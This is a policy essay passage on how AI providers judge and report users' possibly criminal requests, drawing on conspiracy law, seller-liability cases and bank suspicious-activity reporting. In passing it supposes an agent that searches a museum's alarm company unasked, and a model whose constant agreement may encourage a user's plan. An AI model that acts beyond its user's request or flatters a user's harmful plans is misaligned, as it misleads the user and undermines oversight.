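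OpenAI allows users to appeal and says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". A useful review needs someone who didn't make the first decision and who reads the user's explanation before the first reviewer's conclusion. Otherwise, the second reviewer may be persuaded by the same interpretation of the user's requests. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the account and correct any safety summary, risk score or training label that came from the mistake.

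A provider that refers a user to the police often has to wait before telling him, since warning a dangerous person that the police are coming could get someone killed, but it need not wait indefinitely. Canada's privacy law requires a company that discloses a living person's information in an emergency to inform that person in writing without delay. The US emergency exception has no such rule, so a provider should set its own date for telling the user and postpone it only if the police give a good reason. By then the user may need a copy of the conversation to defend himself, and he should be able to get one even if he has been banned.

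Outsiders also need figures to judge whether these decisions are any good. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it hasn't committed to particular measures. The most useful ones would be:

- how many accounts the monitors flagged, how many a person reviewed and how many received each response;
- how many referrals went to each country, for what kind of harm, and how many concerned threats to the provider itself;
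- how many users the provider banned over possible violence without referring them;
- how long it took to report a message after the user sent it;
- how many referrals led to a charge, to help without a charge or to nothing, and in how many the provider never learned the result;
- how many users appealed, and how many won;
- how often independent reviewers disagreed with a random sample of decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

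US law already requires part of this. Under Section 2702, the Attorney General must report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, including the basis for disclosure in cases that investigators closed without charges. This requirement covers referrals to the FBI but not those made directly to a local sheriff.

None of these figures measures error perfectly. An arrest doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack, and the absence of a charge may mean that an early visit worked. The share of successful appeals can also make a provider look more accurate than it is, because a novelist who loses an account may open one with a competitor instead of appealing.

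## Where the comparison with criminal law breaks down

Jurors in a conspiracy trial and reviewers at an AI provider both have to decide whether a harmless act was part of a criminal plan. But most users act alone and mostly ask questions. The provider also judges them earlier than a court would, has different powers, and has already helped them by the time it judges them.

### Planning alone

Conspiracy law can accept a trivial overt act because the prosecution must also prove an agreement, which creates most of the danger. People who have agreed to rob a bank together can divide the work, share what they know and shame each other out of quitting. Someone planning alone can drop the idea without explaining himself to anyone, and he has no accomplice who could testify about what he meant.

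A model that plays along with a user does not supply the agreement that a conspiracy requires. The prosecution in Valle's case had to prove that somebody else truly agreed with him, and a model that replies "Good plan" has not agreed to take part in a robbery. A reviewer who applies the low overt act standard to a lone user therefore leaves out the rule's other requirement, the agreement, and needs independent evidence of the user's purpose in its place.

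AI weakens part of this contrast. A group is dangerous partly because its members can do things that one person can't, and a capable model can give a lone user some of the skill and labour he would otherwise need accomplices for. A swindler who wants to write to 5,000 people in six languages no longer has to recruit translators. Loyalty and pressure among members also make a group dangerous. That mostly doesn't carry over to a lone user with a model, although a model that keeps agreeing with him may encourage him. The added skill and labour are a reason to look at lone users earlier in fraud or weapons cases, where lack of skill or labour used to be the obstacle. They are a weak reason in the museum case, because a small burglary takes little of either.

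### Questions and actions

Questions are usually weaker evidence of a plan than purchases, because many more people without a plan ask them. A ski mask costs money, and most people who buy one mean to wear it, whereas asking a model a question takes almost no money or effort, and the answer may be all the person wanted. People read about bank robberies for the same reasons they watch films about them. A provider that penalises questions also discourages people from learning. The First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies, but a curious user loses just as much when a company penalises the question.

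Models now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, so a request can advance a plan. If the user in version B tells an AI agent to hire a van for the night of the 14th, he has spent money, and the agent has done something he would otherwise have had to do himself. The booking helps show how far any plan has gone, but not whether there is one, because it reveals no more about his purpose than a phone call to the hire company would. Someone moving house on the 14th would give the agent the same instruction.

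Agents also make it harder to tell whose idea a step was. Suppose a user writes, "Find out everything you can about this museum before my visit," and the agent looks up the alarm company. The log now includes a search the user never asked for. Conspiracy law counts one member's act against the others because they all joined the plan. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent, which hasn't joined any plan, so the reviewer should count only the steps that the user requested or approved.

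The same problem arises in an ordinary chat. A model may end its answer about selling a tea service by offering to explain what dealers ask about ownership, and the user may type "yes". The fourth museum question would then be much weaker evidence about the user, because it was partly the model's suggestion. A reviewer who reads only the user's half of the conversation would miss this.

The main difference between questions and agent tasks is that a provider can't take back an answer, but it can make an agent ask the user to confirm before paying for the van or sending the email. The provider can then answer an ambiguous question and save its closest checks for the step that would do the damage. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested were bad at recognising that step, so a fixed rule, such as requiring confirmation for every payment, may be more reliable than a monitor.

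### Deciding early and without a defence

A criminal court hears from both sides and must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. A provider usually decides before any harm has happened and before the user knows there is a case, using whatever records it has kept. Valle's lawyers could respond to the messages the prosecution selected by presenting others, but nobody does this in a provider's review unless the provider assigns someone. Before a ban or a referral, the provider could ask a second reviewer to build the best innocent explanation from the whole record. Few cases get that far, so this would add little work.

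The provider also has interests that a judge doesn't. If it misses an attacker, it may face lawsuits and bad press, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, but if it wrongly bans a novelist, it loses one subscription and rarely hears about it again. A company that follows its own interests will therefore tend to be too harsh in cases that could bring lawsuits or bad press, even if every reviewer is honest.

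Deciding early has the advantage that the decision need not be final. A court must convict or acquit on the evidence at trial, and the state generally can't retry someone who is acquitted. An AI provider can answer a question and reconsider if the user later writes something more revealing. If in doubt, it can often wait or ask the user for clarification, though waiting is a bad choice if the possible harm is both grave and imminent.

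### Refusing without punishing

A provider can't imprison anyone, so it may seem entitled to act on less evidence than a court needs. For example, a hardware shop can refuse to sell a crowbar to a man who is talking about his neighbour's back door, without having to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he plans a burglary.

This is convincing for a single answer, particularly a dangerous one, but less so for a ban from a tool that someone depends on. The man can buy a crowbar elsewhere. A freelance translator who does all her work through one AI account may lose clients while she appeals, and an employee may have to explain to her manager why a company has cut her off for "violent activities". The damage to the translator may last a week if rival providers will take her, but if providers shared lists of banned users, one reviewer's mistake could shut her out of most of the market. Although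 a ban is not a criminal penalty, she could lose more money from it than from many fines.

The argument fails for referrals. The provider still punishes nobody, but it gives the user's name to people who can search, arrest and prosecute. A defender of referrals could argue, partly correctly, that the provider needs only enough evidence to justify a closer look, because the police and courts apply their own standards afterwards. The rules for banks rest on the same reasoning. But officers can be at the user's door before any court has considered the evidence, and they may assume that a large company would not have called without good reason.

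### Sellers who know what a buyer is doing

A provider supplies the thing whose use it is judging, so it is more like the shop that sold the ski mask than the jurors who judge it. Judges have often had to decide when selling lawful goods makes a seller part of the buyer's crime. Their main concern was the seller's guilt, but to settle it they had to consider what an order reveals about the buyer, much as a reviewer must consider what a request reveals about the user.

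In *United States v. Falcone* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1940), five suppliers had sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which reached illegal distillers around Utica, New York. A jury convicted them of conspiracy, along with sixteen people who ran stills. The evidence against two of the suppliers, the Falcones, was that their sugar sales rose while the stills were working, that one had talked to distillers, and that both had been to a restaurant where some of the conspirators ate, in one case to collect for the Red Cross. Another supplier had told a distiller "your business is too risky" when refusing him credit.

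The Court agreed with the appeals court that the five convictions had to be reversed. Some of the suppliers may have known what their customers were making, but that did not prove they knew of a conspiracy, and the evidence about quantities was too vague to prove it either.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Buffalo mail-order drug company that sold morphine to Dr John Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. In late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month, each twice that strength, which was at least 300 times what an average doctor needed.

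In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics also warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27% of 204 convicted doctors were its customers, though the country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers. The company stopped advertising morphine in lots of 5,000 but kept offering discounts on lots of 500 and 1,000. It once mailed Tate a red sticker suggesting that he think ahead and take advantage of the discounts.

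Justice Rutledge reasoned that anything can be used in a crime, but that some goods are much more likely to be, and that the seller should know this from the nature of the goods. His example was the machine gun, whose usual private buyers were "gangsters, not hunters or small boys". Large orders or hard selling might arouse no more than suspicion if the product were sugar, but could be conclusive if it were morphine. The nature of the goods therefore helped to prove that the company knew what Tate was doing. It also helped to prove that the company meant to help him, together with the company's discounts and its profits, which gave it a "stake in the venture". The overt acts were the sales, which would otherwise have been lawful.

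Louis Lauria, the defendant in *People v. Lauria* (1967), ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. He kept separate records for them and told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution and listed nine overt acts. The trial court dismissed the charge, and the California Court of Appeal agreed that his knowledge did not show that he intended to promote his customers' business.

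Justice Fleming described three situations in which such an intention can follow from knowledge:

- the seller has a stake in the crime, such as a landlord who charges a prostitute a grossly inflated rent;
- the goods have no lawful use, such as marked cards sold to a casino;
- the buyer orders far more than any lawful purpose needs, or illegal buyers make up much of the seller's trade.

None of these applied to Lauria. He charged the prostitutes no more than his other customers, they did not make up an unusual share of his business, and nurses and nightclub entertainers might also need calls answered at odd hours. The California Court of Appeal had less to infer in a companion case, *People v. Roy*, because there was evidence that the operator of another answering service had referred a supposed prostitute to a source of business.

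Fleming added that for a serious crime, knowledge alone may be enough. His examples were an answering service that knowingly takes ransom calls for kidnappers, and an English case in which a man supplied cutting equipment to someone he knew would use it to break into a bank. But the court would not extend this to misdemeanours such as prostitution, where it feared "amateur law enforcement and private officiousness", and it left open whether the rule covers every felony.

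### Requests as goods

The museum questions are like sugar. Nearly everyone who asks them has an ordinary reason, so even a steady run of them should raise little more than suspicion. Detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus are more like morphine. Few people need them, and those who do usually work somewhere that can confirm it, so a vague or changing explanation should count for much more. The comparison is imperfect because Congress had restricted morphine, while providers mostly draw up their own lists of dangerous subjects. A provider that put alarm systems on its list could make an ordinary question about them look sinister just by listing the subject.

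The quantity ordered was strong evidence in *Direct Sales* because the Court knew how much morphine an ordinary doctor used. A provider needs a similar benchmark for people in the user's apparent situation. Unlike tablets, answers can be reused, so a burglar gains very little by asking for the guards' response time ten times. Quantity matters more when each reply could harm a different person. A firm that trains office staff to recognise scams might need a few dozen fake bank warnings, but training would not explain a request for 10,000, each addressed to a different pensioner.

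A seller's stake in a buyer's crime is evidence only about the seller. If a provider charges the novelist and the burglar the same subscription, it gains nothing from the burglary. But some providers charge by use, and a large fraud operation could be a valuable customer. A sales team that kept offering it discounts after warnings would be acting much like the Buffalo company. Providers would be sensible to keep sales staff out of decisions about suspicious accounts.

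The seriousness of the crime affects both. In version B, a reviewer who has good evidence of the theft and lets the model keep helping with the museum would be in a much worse position than Lauria was, because burglary is generally a felony. For small offences, the court's warning about officiousness weighs against acting, and a provider that learns from a chat that someone plans to dodge a train fare has no good reason to tell anybody.

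Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, applies similar reasoning to AI companies themselves by comparing two prosecutions. Managers of the website Backpage had edited prostitution advertisements to hide what was being sold, coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and built the business around these advertisements. A jury convicted three of the managers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial.

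Just Security identifies three factors from these cases that help show criminal intent: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company shaped its business around them. It concludes that a provider of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be guilty just because it knew some users would misuse the model.

The point about detail is awkward for AI because models, unlike sugar merchants, tailor their answers. If the user in version B describes the museum's back door and asks how to get through it, a helpful model might give an answer closer to Backpage's coaching than to FedEx's deliveries. The company may not have intended that answer or even seen it, so it's hard to blame the company for one reply. But it has a weaker excuse if it keeps seeing such replies and changes nothing.

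The sellers' cases also assume that a person knew what the buyer intended. A model can process a user's plain statement of intent without any employee reading it, and it is unclear when the provider then counts as knowing. If liability depends on knowledge, a provider might be tempted to stop checking for misuse. Criminal law partly addresses this through willful blindness, under which courts may treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts as knowing them. It would be better to have liability rules that don't reward providers for avoiding knowledge.

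These rules set only a minimum. In *Direct Sales*, the Court suggested that even a seller who knows the buyer's purpose may have "fairly broad latitude" to keep selling without encouraging him. Lauria did roughly that and was not a conspirator. An AI provider should hold itself to a higher standard than avoiding conspiracy, but the sellers' cases offer little guidance on how to treat a customer it merely suspects.

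### How banks report suspicions

Banks in the United States send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury that collects financial intelligence. The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), requires a report when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting laws, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer. The last ground applies only if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

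"Reason to suspect" requires much less than proof, and it covers suspicions the bank should have had but didn't. The bank normally has 30 days to report after it detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In an urgent case, it must also call the police or another suitable authority immediately.

The rules also apply to patterns of ordinary transactions. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and splitting up a payment to avoid the report is a crime, called structuring, that one person can commit alone. A $9,500 deposit is lawful in itself but becomes part of a crime if the customer chose the amount to avoid a report.

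In guidance issued with banking regulators, FinCEN (2025) explained that a series of deposits near $10,000 does not by itself require a bank to file a report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the deposits to avoid reporting requirements. A baker's weekly deposits of $9,500 may look suspicious but simply be the shop's takings. The museum questions raise a similar difficulty, and the rule likewise takes purpose into account as well as pattern.

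But a bank has two advantages over an AI provider. It has checked who the customer is and often knows what he does for a living, so it can tell whether a deposit is unusual for him. It may also be looking at a crime that has already happened, because in a structuring case the deposits themselves can be the crime. The museum questions could at most be preparation for one.

The rule protects banks from liability to the customer for reporting a suspicious transaction, and forbids them to reveal the report. Similar protection makes some sense for AI providers, which might otherwise not report a real threat for fear of being sued. Permanent secrecy is harder to defend, because a police officer may read about the bank's suspicion years later without ever hearing the customer's explanation.

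### The problem of too many reports

A bank may face a large fine for failing to file a necessary report, but it risks very little by filing an unnecessary one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) uses an economic model to show that banks report too much when the fines for not reporting are excessive. The extra reports can leave investigators with less information, because the important ones become harder to pick out.

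Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So pressure from a regulator need not lead banks to file poor reports. Takáts's argument is about excessive fines, and inspectors can assess the quality of a bank's work as well as punish its omissions.

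American banks file many suspicious activity reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. That is about 13,000 a day, compared with the roughly two reports a day that OpenAI sends to the police. The UK had 866,616 suspicious activity reports in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by a lobby group for banks, found that the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement's follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to a further inquiry. If that rate held for all the banks, only about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. The reports are probably useful more often than that, because investigators can search them without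 contacting the bank.

FinCEN's own figures can support either side. In 2025, 11.7% of new criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a report that a bank or another business filed under the same law, usually a suspicious activity report. But 88.6% of the agency's new investigations had at least one report connected with the main subject. The reports seem to be far more useful for investigating people already under suspicion than for finding new suspects.

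In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) concludes that the reporting system doesn't work. His comparison is too harsh because most of the 28.7 million are routine reports of large cash transactions, while his estimate of 275 appears to cover only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. The estimate also covers only one of the 464 agencies with access to the database. But he is right that providing useful background on a known suspect is different from discovering a crime, and that police could often get such background with a warrant.

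Nobody can settle the argument properly because there are too few records of whether banks' reports help law enforcement. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports or whether the reports affected their cases, so FinCEN could not tell banks which ones had helped. An AI provider would have the same trouble if the police never told it what became of its referrals, and its reviewers would keep making the same mistakes.

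The cash reports show the problem with automatic triggers. Banks have to file one whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, whatever the reason for it. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only a small percentage of them. A provider that referred every user who mentioned a bomb would probably also send police many reports that nobody read.

Regulators have begun to ask for fewer, better reports. When FinCEN (2025) announced the guidance on structuring, a Treasury official said that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". The following April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule to judge banks' programmes more by their effectiveness against crime and less by technical compliance. Software may work against this aim. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce a surge of reports without making them more useful, and an AI provider could automate its own referrals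 just as easily.

Governments may also want to use a reporting system for other purposes. *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans' bank accounts*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, describes allegations by members of Congress that FinCEN and the FBI circulated broad descriptions of customers and encouraged banks to report anyone who matched. If that is true, the agencies used a system meant for reporting banks' suspicions to search through customers whom no bank had suspected. Chat records would be even more tempting to governments, since they reveal what people think as well as what they buy.

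An AI provider could usefully copy the bank rule's requirement to look for a reasonable explanation, its deadlines and its protection for honest reports. Large fines for every missed report would be a mistake, because false referrals harm users greatly and the provider very little.

### Five bodies of law compared

Each body of law fits a different part of the provider's job. The table lists each one's main question, the decision it could help with, and what a provider would have to find elsewhere.

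| Body of law | Main question | Provider decision it fits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Did people agree to commit a crime, and did one of them act to further it? | Whether a request belongs to a plan that other evidence supports | People who plan alone, and a method for finding out why someone made a request |
| Attempt | Did someone who intended a crime go far enough towards committing it? | How far a plan has gone, and whether an agent's next action would begin the crime | Most early preparation, including nearly all questions |
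| Police suspicion | Do specific facts, taken together, justify a brief stop? | Whether to read more of the record or ask the user about it | Counts of innocent people who do the same things, and grounds for a ban |
| Supplier liability | Did the seller know of the buyer's crime and mean to help? | Which subjects need more care, and when to stop helping | What to do about a user whom the provider only suspects |
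| Bank reporting | Is there reason to suspect a crime, and no reasonable explanation? | How to examine, record and send a referral | The user's side of the story, and reliable information about what the reports achieved |
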